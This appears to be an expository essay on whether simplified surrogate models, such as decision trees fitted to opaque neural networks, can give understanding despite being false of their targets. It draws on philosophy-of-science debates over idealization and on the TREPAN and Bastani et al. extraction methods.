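# Scientific Models and the Understanding of Opaque Machine Learning Systems

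## Opaque systems, surrogate models and the question

Surrogate models are simple models of machine learning systems that are too complex for people to follow. A bank may use such a system to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a hospital may use one to help with a diagnosis. Nobody at either institution can say how the system arrives at a particular estimate, and often its developers cannot either. A surrogate gives nearly the same outputs as the complex system, and its workings are short enough to read. Building surrogates is part of explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops methods for making such systems or their outputs understandable. The practice raises a philosophical problem, because a surrogate is usually not a true description of the complex system, and philosophers disagree about whether a false description can explain something or help anyone understand it.

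### Why a readable network can be opaque

Supervised learning is the most common form of machine learning. Developers give an algorithm many cases with the right answers, and the algorithm searches for a function that predicts the answers to new cases. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) borrows the example of a system that assesses loan risk. The cases are past applicants, with data such as income, age and home address, and the answer in each case is whether the person repaid on time. The trained system then uses a new applicant's data to estimate the bank's risk.

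The function is often an artificial neural network. As Stein and Raidl (2026) set out in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, a standard network consists of many small functions, the neurons, which stand in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. A neuron multiplies each input by a number, the weight of that connection, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed "activation function" that works roughly as a threshold:

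h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the constant, σ the activation function and h the neuron's output. Developers choose the number of neurons, their arrangement and σ, but the learning algorithm sets the weights. It starts from initial values, measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers, and repeatedly changes the weights to reduce the error.

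A tiny credit network with ten facts about the applicant as inputs, two layers of fifty neurons and one output would have 3,050 weights (500 + 2,500 + 50). In *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, Buijsman and Durán (2024) say that networks typically have millions of weights and that the largest have trillions.

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that such a network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone with access can inspect every weight and a computer can run the calculation. But people lack a way to interpret the weights. A linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of its inputs, so a reader can tell from the weight on income how much the prediction changes with each extra unit of income. A weight deep inside the credit network, by contrast, multiplies the output of a neuron that has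 already mixed all ten facts, and its effect on the result depends on the other neurons. Duede calls the logic of such a network "semantically unintelligible", meaning that nobody can in general translate it into terms of the subject matter (applicants, incomes, debts) and see what each part contributes. Zednik adds that many networks form internal representations of abstract properties that do not correspond to single weights, so a person could know every weight and still miss what matters most for an explanation.

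The term for this condition, opacity, came from an older discussion of computer simulation. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t when X does not know, at t, "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". If X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all, the process is essentially epistemically opaque to X. He had in mind simulations that run through too many steps, too fast, for any human to examine and justify each one. He later used the term "representational opacity" for neural networks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) connects this kind of opacity with the fact that the quantities a network constructs internally may have no clear meaning to specialists in the field.

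Humphreys defines opacity as a relation between a process and a person. Zednik emphasizes that a loan system can therefore be opaque to the applicant but less so to the engineer, and that an element relevant to one of them may be useless to the other. A trained system is an opaque model, or black box, for a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even if that person can read its parameters.

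Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys's definition leaves it unclear which elements are relevant and what it takes to know them. If the steps of a simulation are few and large, a scientist can know a good deal about all of them, and the simulation no longer counts as opaque. If the steps are single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart also imagines a scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked all the relevant details of a simulation's computations. She may still lack understanding because she cannot see which earlier values made a later value what it is, or say what would have happened if one step had gone differently. Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

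He restricts his argument to simulations, but Susan's position is very like that of a developer who has a complete list of weights. The amendment matters a good deal for surrogate models. A simpler model that leaves out most of a system's elements could hardly reduce opacity if opacity were only missing knowledge of those elements, but it might if opacity is a difficulty in understanding.

Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, which is ignorance of the patterns that a trained network encodes, from learning opacity, which is a lack of understanding of how the weights evolve during training. Surrogate models address prediction opacity.

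### A surrogate for a credit network

Suppose that an analyst wants to make the credit network with ten inputs understandable to loan officers, and fits a decision tree to it. A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in a verdict. This one is invented for illustration and has three tests, on income, missed payments and debt:

- income below 25,000 a year, with a missed payment in the past twelve months: high risk
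- income below 25,000 a year, with no missed payment: low risk
- income of 25,000 or more, with debts above half of income: high risk
- income of 25,000 or more, with debts of half of income or less: low risk

A loan officer can keep the whole tree in mind. The analyst fitted it to the network's outputs, not the repayment records, because its purpose is to approximate the network. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), the philosopher Andrés Páez writes this aim as M(x) ≈ f(x). The surrogate M is a model of another model, the opaque target f, and should give roughly the same output as f for an input x. Páez notes that such simple surrogates work only where the inputs stand for things that users recognize. Income qualifies, but the brightness of a single pixel in a scan probably does not.

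Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with its target's on a stated set of inputs. If the tree and the network classify 920 of 1,000 applicants the same way, the tree's fidelity on those applicants is 92 percent. Accuracy measures how closely a model's outputs agree with what the applicants went on to do.

The tree can mislead in two ways. Its verdict differs from the network's for 80 of the 1,000 applicants. For the other 920 the verdicts match, but the network might have used different factors to reach them. It might rely heavily on home address, which could correlate with income closely enough for a test on income to give the same results. An applicant refused because of her address would then read the tree and wrongly conclude that her income was the reason.

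The tree counts as a global method because it covers the whole network. Local methods explain a single output, such as the refusal of one applicant. Some of them also fit a small surrogate, but it is meant to approximate the network only for inputs close to that case.

### Explanation and the kinds of understanding

Whether the tree makes the network more intelligible depends on what explanation and understanding are. Beisbart and Räz (2022) observe in *Philosophy of science at sea* that philosophers of science debated the nature of both long before machine learning gave that debate a practical use.

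An explanation consists of an explanandum, the thing that needs explaining (here, a refusal), and an explanans, which does the explaining. Philosophers of science have traditionally held that explanation is factive, meaning that the statements of both must be true. Without that condition, the theory of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning bodies gave off, would still count as explaining fire.

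Understanding-why, or understanding why a particular fact holds, takes more than knowing the reason on most accounts. A loan applicant who learns that the bank turned her down because of her debts knows why it did so. On the account Beisbart adopts from the philosopher Alison Hills, to understand why, she must also be able to draw conclusions about similar cases, such as whether she would have got the loan with half the debt.

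To have objectual understanding of a system or subject is to grasp how its parts depend on one another. Someone who understood the credit network in this way could say how its inputs work together across the whole range of applicants. Buijsman and Durán quote a definition that allows the connections a person grasps to be explanatory, or merely logical or probabilistic. Under this broad definition, a tree that records only which inputs go with which verdicts could provide objectual understanding.

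"Objectual" is easy to confuse with "objective". Understanding is objectual when a person understands a whole system rather than a single fact. It is objective when facts about the thing understood can show it to be mistaken, so a mere feeling of comprehension does not qualify. A loan officer who has studied a misleading tree, for example, may feel that she grasps the entire network. Her supposed understanding is objectual in scope but not objective. An engineer who finds that a refusal came from a typing error in the income field has objective understanding of that one refusal, though he may have almost no objectual understanding of the network.

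The last pair of terms comes from a footnote in Páez's *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019). Direct understanding of a phenomenon is factive and rests on a literal description of the explanatory elements. Models can lead indirectly to objective understanding, although they are not literally true of their targets. Páez spells out only the direct kind, so the reader must infer the indirect kind by contrast. His precedent is the idealized scientific model. An idealization deliberately distorts or omits something to make a target easier to study, as when a physicist treats a slope as frictionless.

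The contrast does not fit the credit network well. The list of 3,050 weights describes the network literally, but knowing the weights, like Susan's knowledge of her simulation, does not amount to understanding, direct or otherwise. The tree is easy to grasp but does not literally describe anything inside the network.

### Understanding a network and understanding the world through it

Scientists also use neural networks to study nature, and much of the philosophical writing on opacity is about that use. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from geometric ones. It was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, so some connection probably existed. By measuring how sensitive the network's error was to each input, they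 narrowed the inputs to three geometric quantities and formed a conjecture about them. According to Duede, the network guided the mathematicians' attention but played no part in justifying the result, so its opacity did no harm. A little knowledge of the network still helped, because they had to find out which inputs it depended on.

Sullivan (2022) defends the more general claim that a lack of evidence linking a network to a phenomenon, rather than the network's complexity or opacity, is what chiefly limits the understanding scientists gain of the phenomenon through the network. The claim is still disputed, and Jensen (2026) takes it up in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*. Both this debate and the one over surrogates involve comparisons between machine learning and scientific modelling. Sullivan likens the network itself to a simple scientific model of some part of the world, whereas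 Páez likens the surrogate to a scientific model of the network.

The subject here is understanding the network. If a network misjudges some applicants, a tree with perfect fidelity to it would misjudge the same applicants, and this would not make the tree a worse surrogate. Trust is a separate matter, since people can come to trust a method without understanding how it works, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes.

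### Two questions

The dispute over surrogate models conflates two questions. The first is whether philosophers' theories of scientific explanation apply to opaque systems at all. The second is whether a model that is simple and false of an opaque system can give objective understanding of it. Answering one question does not settle the other, and the published positions combine the answers in several ways.

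Páez thinks surrogate models can provide understanding of a black box but not explanation, because explanation requires a truth that nobody can supply for a black box, while models can do without it. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, whose 2019 paper Páez disputes, keep the philosophical and psychological accounts of explanation as their standard, and treat the resemblance between surrogates and scientific models as a reason for XAI not to concentrate on surrogates. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, connects the interpretability of machine learning with scientific and mathematical explanation, which favours the view that surrogates explain and is compatible with either answer about understanding. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, still speaks of explanations but accepts that XAI must put intelligibility ahead of completeness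 and even realism, and thinks this is broadly right. Critics who hold that no one should trust a false account of a system deny that surrogates provide understanding, whatever they say about explanation. Surrogates might also provide both. If good scientific explanations themselves contain idealizations, a surrogate tree could count as an explanation of the network and would not need a separate defence as a substitute for one.

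## Explanation, truth and understanding in the philosophy of science, 1948 to 2017

The modern debate about scientific explanation usually starts from *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, in which Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) argued that scientists explain an event by deriving it from general laws. In one of their examples, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury drops for a moment and then climbs quickly. The glass warms first and expands, which makes more room for the mercury. The mercury then warms and expands by more than the glass. Statements about the thermometer and the water, together with laws describing how glass and mercury expand and conduct heat, entail that the column will first drop and then rise.

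They set four conditions on such an explanation. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain general laws that the derivation needs, it must be testable by experiment or observation, and its statements must be true.

Hempel and Oppenheim considered a weaker fourth condition, which requires only that the available evidence strongly support the explanans. They rejected it because a correct explanation could then become incorrect when new evidence came in. When new evidence counts against an account, people say that it only seemed correct before, not that it was correct until then.

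Phlogiston is again the usual example. Eighteenth-century chemists had reasonable evidence for the theory, so under the weaker condition it would have been the correct explanation of fire in 1750 and an incorrect one by 1800. Páez notes that the truth condition also excludes the caloric theory of heat and Ptolemy's astronomy.

Such cases show that some falsehoods ruin an explanation, but not that every falsehood in an explanans does, as the truth condition requires. Phlogiston is an extreme case, because the substance that was supposed to do the explaining does not exist. Most of the later debate is about falsehoods that scientists put into their models on purpose.

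### The feeling of understanding and the theoretical kind

Páez counts Wesley Salmon and Hempel, in his later work, among the philosophers who treated understanding as a psychological by-product of explanation, and therefore as outside the scope of a philosophical theory. This description only partly fits the 1948 paper, in which Hempel and Oppenheim distinguish a feeling of familiarity from understanding in a "theoretical, or cognitive, sense", which means showing that the phenomenon is a case of some general regularity.

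They give several reasons for not relying on the feeling. Falling bodies are more familiar to most people than the law of gravitation that explains them, so an explanation need not replace something strange with something familiar. Talk of a "vital force" in living things sounds familiar but explains nothing, because it comes with no laws or tests. They also describe a town that has suffered long bombing. People can sympathize as easily with the idea that its morale has collapsed as with the idea that it has grown defiant.

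On this view, only the feeling of understanding is a by-product. Theoretical understanding comes with any sound explanation, so a philosopher with a good theory of explanation has little more to say about understanding. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, suggests that this history may be one reason most philosophers who write about understanding still discuss only the kind that explanations give.

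### Understanding as the grasp of an explanation

When philosophers of science began to study understanding as a subject of its own, many still tied it to explanation. Salmon held that understanding results from our ability to construct scientific explanations. Kareem Khalifa proposed in 2012 that a person understands a phenomenon by knowing that the explanans and the explanandum are true and knowing the correct explanatory link between them. He argued that philosophers who already had a theory of explanation, and of how people come to know explanations, did not need a separate theory of understanding. In a 2017 book he still tied understanding to explanation but emphasized that it comes in degrees, improving as a person grasps more of the correct explanations of a phenomenon and as that grasp comes closer to scientific knowledge.

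Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, defends what he calls the simple view, that someone has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. He means this to hold whichever theory of explanation is right, whether explanations are deductions, tables of statistics, unifying patterns or descriptions of causes.

Strevens disagrees with Khalifa about whether grasping is more than knowing. He imagines someone who knows Newton's laws and has learned from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but who cannot see how. Strevens denies that this person understands Kepler's laws, because they know every part of the explanation but have not directly apprehended how the parts fit together. In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Khalifa says that students who learn a correct explanation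 by rote have some understanding, though not much, and would gain more by learning further details and better explanations. The disagreement may be partly about where on a scale the word "understanding" begins to apply.

Any defense of the simple view must account for the fact that people can understand false theories. A historian of chemistry can understand the phlogiston theory very well, in the sense of being able to use it to construct the explanations of burning that would be correct if the theory were true. Strevens calls this "understanding with". The chemists who believed the theory could do the same, but they did not understand why things burn. Similarly, creationists who think that a flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year do not understand how the canyon formed, however clear their story is to them. On the simple view, then, understanding why something happens requires truth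 because explanation does.

### Lipton's cases

Peter Lipton, a philosopher at Cambridge, tried to separate understanding from explanation in his 2009 essay "Understanding without Explanation", though he still thought the two were related. In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, he had used "understanding" as the name for the intrinsic good that explanations provide. In the 2009 essay, as Khalifa reports it, he identified understanding with the knowledge that an explanation provides: knowledge of causes, of what is necessary, of what is possible, or of how different phenomena belong together. If people can get the same knowledge another way, they can understand without having an explanation.

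An orrery is a mechanical model of the solar system. A planet such as Mars sometimes appears from Earth to stop and move backwards against the stars, and someone who turns the handle of an orrery can see how this happens as the Earth overtakes it. She may be unable to put what she has learned into words. Lipton held that an explanation must be explicit, so this person has causal knowledge, and therefore understanding, but no explanation. He made the same claim about a scientist who becomes expert at running a complicated machine and learns what affects what without being able to state it.

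Darwin's comparison of nature with animal breeding is a different sort of case, which Páez, following Lipton, cites as an example of understanding that comes from an analogy. Gibson (2025) notes that Darwin had settled on arguing by this analogy some twenty years before he published *On the Origin of Species*, although it faced an obvious difficulty, since breeders produce new varieties and he needed a process that produces species. Breeders did not make the wild species, so describing what they do does not explain how those species arose, but it helps people see how selection could work on a larger scale.

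Lipton also described a rigged boxing match. The better boxer has agreed to lose in the tenth round, but a lucky punch knocks him out in the fifth. Lipton thought that someone who knows only about the agreement has some understanding of why the boxer lost, since he would have lost even without the punch.

Strevens and Khalifa both defend explanation against these cases. Strevens rejects the cases. He argues that a person can grasp an explanation without being able to state it, so the user of the orrery has one, while the boxing spectator has the wrong explanation and only thinks he understands. Khalifa accepts that each of Lipton's cases involves some understanding, but argues that a correct and reasonably good explanation would always provide more. Someone who knows about both the punch and the agreement understands the result better than someone who knows only about the agreement. Someone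 who can use the orrery and also describe what it shows has everything the silent user has, and also knows which words refer to which causes. Khalifa concludes that explanation is the ideal by which we should measure other routes to understanding.

Khalifa's reply is more cautious and leaves Lipton's literal claim standing. It is also of limited use where good explanations are hard to come by, because knowing that a better explanation exists in principle does not help someone who has no access to it. For that person, the orrery may be the best thing available. The dispute over the orrery seems to depend mostly on whether "explanation" covers things that people cannot put into words. Khalifa illustrates this with a man who cannot speak and uses sign language to tell others what a switch does. The man is clearly explaining, and it is hard to draw a principled line between his signs and the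 gestures of someone who demonstrates the switch by flipping it.

However, the orrery does not support the idea that falsehoods can provide understanding. Its proportions may be wrong, but what the user learns from it about planetary motion is true. A person could accept Lipton's argument separating understanding from explanation and still insist that whatever provides understanding must be true. The case against that requirement rests on idealized models.

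### The ideal gas

Hempel and Oppenheim themselves mention gases, as an example of explanation at several levels. The gas law explains why a gas expands when it warms at constant pressure, and the kinetic theory, which describes a gas as a collection of moving molecules, explains the gas law. For an ideal gas the law is

PV = nRT

where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T the absolute temperature and R a constant. If the amount and the temperature stay the same, then PV stays the same. This is Boyle's law, and it means that halving the volume doubles the pressure. One mole of gas at 27 °C and a pressure of 1 bar fills about 24.9 litres. When a piston slowly squeezes it into 12.45 litres at the same temperature, the pressure should rise to 2 bar.

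The kinetic theory gives a simple reason for this. Suppose a molecule of mass m flies back and forth along a box of length L at speed v. It hits the end wall once every 2L/v seconds and passes on a momentum of 2mv each time, so the average force on the wall is 2mv divided by 2L/v, or mv²/L. If the box is half as long, the molecule hits the wall twice as often and just as hard. The force doubles, and since the wall has the same area, so does the pressure. Physicists get the full law by adding up the contributions of all the molecules and using the fact that their average mv² is proportional to the temperature.

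In this derivation the molecules take up no space and exert no forces on one another. No such molecules exist. Real molecules have a size, and they attract one another at short distances. In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals published an equation with a correction for each of these facts:

P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V²

The constant b corrects for the size of the molecules, which leaves them less room to move in, and a for their attraction, which weakens their impact on the walls. Both constants differ from gas to gas. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C, with a = 3.64 and b = 0.0427 in units of litres, bars and moles, the two equations give these pressures:

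| Volume (litres) | Ideal gas law (bar) | Van der Waals equation (bar) |
|---|---|---|
| 24.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12.45 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 0.50 | 49.9 | 40.0 |
| 0.25 | 99.8 | 62.1 |

Halving the larger volume very nearly doubles the pressure under either equation. With the corrections, halving the half-litre volume raises the pressure by a factor of only about 1.55. With slightly more compression, at about 67 bar, real carbon dioxide at this temperature begins to turn into liquid. Pushing the piston in then produces more liquid while the pressure hardly changes, so Boyle's law fails altogether.

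Taken literally, the derivation violates the 1948 truth condition, because some of its premises are false. The explanandum is not strictly true either, since no real gas obeys PV = nRT exactly. Yet physicists and their students take the derivation to show why squeezing a gas raises its pressure, and few people would class it with phlogiston. Philosophers have drawn different lessons from such cases.

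### Elgin: falsehoods that are true enough

The epistemologist Catherine Elgin concludes that understanding does not have to be factive. Páez, who follows her, reports that she considers idealizations an essential part of what scientists understand about the world, and one that science could not get rid of. She calls them "felicitous falsehoods". A model has to stand for the thing modelled and draw attention to features the thing really has, and a good model is "true enough". It can be true enough because it is approximately true, because it departs from the truth only in irrelevant respects, or because it is wrong only in cases its users do not care about.

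The ideal gas model is true enough in all of these ways for someone studying air at ordinary pressures, but not for an engineer filling cylinders with carbon dioxide at 60 bar, because the model breaks down under those conditions. Elgin accepts this and says that whether a representation is true enough depends on the context.

Accepting this makes it hard to exclude phlogiston. Elgin can reply that a true-enough model must not mislead its users about the features it highlights. Metals gain weight when they burn, but a chemist who thinks burning releases a substance will expect them to lose weight, at least until he adds a special assumption. Yet a chemist who never weighs anything could use the theory for a long time without trouble, and if his purposes set the standard, phlogiston seems true enough for him. Elgin's view therefore needs some limit on which purposes count. The most natural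 limit is an interest in what actually happens when things burn, but this restores much of the requirement that a theory be true.

Her view fits the history of the gas laws well. Van der Waals's equation is more accurate than the ideal gas law, but it is not exact either, and physicists still teach the older law. They would presumably have dropped it if they saw its false assumptions only as errors to be corrected.

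### Strevens: idealizations that mark what makes no difference

Strevens agrees that idealized models are false when read literally and that scientists gain understanding from them, but he denies that what scientists grasp is false. He argues that there must be some standard by which the ideal gas model explains and the creationists' flood does not, and that any such standard requires certain facts to hold if a model is to explain anything. He calls the statement of those facts the model's explanatory content. He considers an explanation correct if its explanatory content is true, even if its literal content is false.

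On this account, an idealization is an indirect way of stating that something makes no difference. When physicists explain why Boyle's law approximately holds by setting the long-range forces between molecules to zero, they are claiming that these forces make no difference to whether it does. Similarly, biologists who assume an infinite population when explaining the spread of a trait are claiming that population size, and therefore genetic drift, made no difference to that spread. These claims can be true even though the forces are not zero and no population is infinite.

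The figures for carbon dioxide can be used to test the claim about gases. In van der Waals's equation, the attraction between molecules lowers the pressure by about 0.006 bar when the mole of gas fills 24.9 litres, and by about 58 bar when it fills a quarter of a litre. So the explanatory content is true only of the thin gas, and the model explains only that gas's behaviour. This result is welcome because the explanation stops being correct just where the law becomes inaccurate. The account also has no difficulty with phlogiston, because the claim that burning bodies release a substance cannot be read as a claim about what makes no difference to burning.

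But 0.006 bar is not zero, so the attraction makes no difference to Boyle's law only if we have already decided how close an approximation needs to be. That decision looks much like Elgin's judgment that a departure from the truth is irrelevant. Strevens can reply that once the degree of approximation is fixed, whether the forces matter to it is a plain fact. That seems right, so context has a role in his account, but a smaller one than in Elgin's.

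The forces between molecules raise a further problem. Molecules with no size and no forces would never collide, and collisions are the main way a real gas settles to a single temperature. So the forces do not matter to the ratio of the two pressures in a thin gas, but they help to bring about the uniform temperature that the derivation of Boyle's law assumes. Strevens could treat that temperature as given and ask only what makes a difference after that, so whether the forces matter depends on exactly what is being explained.

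Strevens and Elgin differ most sharply over the state of mind of the person who understands. A student might learn the derivation, believe that gas molecules really exert no forces on one another, and still predict the pressure of thin gases correctly. By Strevens's standard she is missing part of the explanation, since she has not grasped that the forces exist and make no difference. Elgin's standard seems to credit her with more understanding, at least as long as her mistake never matters to what she is doing. Strevens's standard handles this case better, because the student will be unable to deal with a dense gas, and a teacher would say that she has not fully understood. It is less clear that working scientists always know what their idealizations stand for, as his account requires.

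### Kvanvig and Mizrahi: truth at the centre

Jonathan Kvanvig and Moti Mizrahi take a position between these two. Páez calls them moderate factivists and says they hold that the central propositions in someone's understanding must be true, while the less central ones may be false. A subway map, which Páez uses to make a related point, illustrates this. It distorts the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels, but passengers can rely on it because its lines, stations and connections are correct.

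For the gas, the moderate view's central claims would presumably be that pressure comes from the impacts of molecules and that molecules in a smaller space hit the walls more often. Both are true. The claim that molecules have no size would be peripheral. On this view, phlogiston theory fails because its central claim is false. This verdict matches the common judgment better than Elgin's standard does.

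The weakness of the moderate view is in the word "central". Without the assumption that molecules have no size and exert no forces, PV = nRT no longer follows, so the derivation depends on the false premises. A defender of the moderate view can replace them with the true premise that in a thin gas the molecules take up very little of the space and the forces between them have very little effect. It follows that Boyle's law holds approximately, and the law is only approximately true anyway. But the moderate view then differs little from Strevens's. Khalifa, too, requires only approximate truth in a correct explanation, so several defenders of a truth condition have moved some way from the 1948 version.

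Other examples more strongly challenge the view that the central claims of an explanation must be true. The epistemologist Duncan Pritchard argued that understanding why something happened requires truth. In his example, someone who blames vandals for a house fire caused by faulty wiring does not understand why the house burned down. Páez responds with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a bridge collapse. The theory is strictly false and central to the analysis, but it would be odd to say that the engineer cannot understand why the bridge fell. Páez concludes that the truth requirement is defensible only in simple cases where someone can list all the relevant causes.

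His example counts against a strict reading of the moderate view, but hardly against Strevens, who can say that the difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's makes no difference to a bridge. It also does not weaken Pritchard's judgment about the fire. If the engineer traced the collapse to the wrong girder, she would be in the same position as the person who blames vandals, and better physics would not help her. The bridge example shows that a person can work with a false background theory and still be right about what caused the event.

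### Potochnik on the spread of idealization

Angela Potochnik had criticized Strevens's theory of explanation before this exchange. According to that theory, a good explanation represents causes and leaves out overly specific details. It can also take some background conditions for granted, which Strevens calls its framework. In the gas example, the constant temperature would be part of the framework. Potochnik (2011), in *Explanation and Understanding*, argues that frameworks are common in scientific practice because they improve explanations. If she is right, the quality of an explanation depends partly on what scientists choose to hold fixed.

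In her 2017 book *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, she goes further and argues that idealization is everywhere in science, that scientists mostly make no effort to remove it, and that this is reasonable because science aims at understanding more than at truth. Páez cites her work to support the point that idealized models simplify complex phenomena and reveal features that are otherwise hard to see. He adds that scientists sometimes represent the same phenomenon with several models that seem incompatible. For example, physicists treat water as a continuous fluid when they calculate how it flows through a pipe, and as separate molecules when they explain how a drop of ink spreads through it.

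Strevens's account can accommodate the water example, since the fact that water is made of molecules makes no difference to its flow in the pipe. The moderate view has more trouble, because the first model's false assumption that the fluid is continuous looks central to it. Potochnik's more serious challenge comes from idealizations that leave out something that does matter. In her view, scientists may ignore a factor with a large effect because they are interested in the pattern that another factor produces.

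Economics is the hardest test here. Economists often assume that people are perfectly rational. Strevens says that a model with this assumption is correct only if irrationality makes no difference to what the economist wants to explain, and he admits that this is often far from obvious. Suppose that irrationality does make a difference, and that a model of rational buyers predicts about half of the change in demand after a price rise. If the economist wants to explain the whole change, Strevens has to call the explanation incorrect. Potochnik can say that the model helps the economist understand what the price contributed, even though it leaves out the other half of the change. Strevens could accept that too if the economist set out to explain only the part due to the price, but then she would need a way to tell that part from the rest, which the model alone does not provide.

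## How surrogate models were built and measured, 1996 to 2018

Physicists who idealize a gas need experiments to find out how the real gas behaves. Someone who builds a surrogate model has an easier target, because it is a computer program that she can run on any input as often as she likes. The standard methods exploit this. An analyst makes a global surrogate in four steps:

1. She gathers inputs, such as the records of past loan applicants, or generates new ones.
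2. She runs the target f on each input x and records the output f(x).
3. She fits a simple model M to these pairs, so that M(x) ≈ f(x).
4. She runs M and f on fresh inputs and measures M's fidelity, that is, how closely the two sets of outputs agree.

For the third step, she can use the same algorithms that learn from real outcomes, but train them on f's outputs instead. The fourth step needs new inputs because a tree with enough branches can reproduce every recorded output and still fail to match f on the next applicant, which statisticians call overfitting. For verdicts such as "approve" and "refuse", fidelity is the percentage of matches, as it was for the credit tree. For numerical outputs, analysts often use the average squared difference between M(x) and f(x).

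### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree from a trained neural network. Many earlier methods worked only for networks with a particular architecture or training procedure. TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, so Craven and Shavlik pointed out that it could also be used on other opaque systems.

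TREPAN addresses a problem with ordinary tree learning. Each test in a tree divides the remaining cases, so the algorithm has to choose the lower tests from very few cases. One data set in the experiments contained 303 heart patients, and four even splits would leave about 19 in each branch. TREPAN makes up the shortage by generating artificial cases. If a branch covers patients over 60 with chest pain, for example, it generates random patients who meet both conditions and runs the network on them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 real or artificial cases before choosing each test.

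The algorithm fills in each of the other facts about an invented patient separately, based on how often each value occurs in the training data. It can therefore produce combinations that rarely or never occur in real people, and the tree will partly reflect the network's outputs for those combinations.

TREPAN also has a rule for deciding which branch to extend next. It gives each branch n the score

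reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the branch, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A branch that receives 20 percent of cases and agrees on half of them scores 0.10. One that receives 50 percent and agrees on nine tenths scores only 0.05, so it has to wait. Growth stops when each branch almost certainly contains a single class, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests.

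They tried the algorithm on four tasks and compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data. The figures are percentages of test cases:

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
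| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The trees fitted to the network predicted the correct answers better than the trees fitted to the data, and the difference was significant on every task except the promoter task. They were also smaller. On the protein-coding DNA task, the C4.5 trees averaged 155 tests and the TREPAN trees averaged 10, although a single TREPAN test can combine several conditions.

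The promoter trees' predictions matched the correct answers more often than they matched the network's predictions. The trees were decent predictors of promoters but the least faithful of the four sets of surrogates, so accuracy is a poor substitute for fidelity when the aim is to understand the network. Craven and Shavlik also did not establish that anyone understood the network better, because they measured comprehensibility by counting the tests and symbols in a tree and did not ask people to use one.

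### The diabetes study

Two decades later, in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) improved the way such algorithms generate cases and gave the resulting trees to human readers. The main model they approximated classified patients as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes.

The model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each case. A person could read any one of the trees but could not keep track of them all. The data came from the medical records of 578 patients at one healthcare provider, 404 for training and 174 for testing. Each record had 384 features, covering diagnoses, prescriptions and demographics. Only 11.8 percent of the patients had diabetes, so the researchers balanced the two classes in the training data.

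The forest was not very accurate. Its F1 score was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of flagged patients who have the condition with the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. If the share of patients with diabetes was also 11.8 percent in the test set, a model that flagged everyone would score about 0.21. However, Bastani, Bastani and Kim report in a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, that the forest predicted significantly better than the simple models they trained directly on the data. The low score may therefore reflect a hard task more than a bad choice of model.

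To build the surrogate, they first estimated how the features occur together among patients, which TREPAN had not done. Their algorithm then grew a tree one test at a time. At the end of each branch it generated 1,000 artificial patients who would arrive there, ran the forest on them, and looked for the test that best separated the high-risk verdicts from the low-risk ones. It measured separation by Gini impurity:

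impurity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂²)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two verdicts. Impurity is 0 when all verdicts are the same and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. A test that sorts an evenly divided group into two halves, each with a 90 to 10 majority, lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.18. The algorithm weighted the reduction from each possible split by the share of patients the split affected, then made the split with the largest weighted reduction. It repeated this process until the tree had the desired size.

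Bastani and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, more sampling brings the tree ever closer to the tree the procedure would build with unlimited queries. More sampling therefore reduces errors from small samples, but it does not guarantee high fidelity, because even the best 31-node tree may be too small to match a forest.

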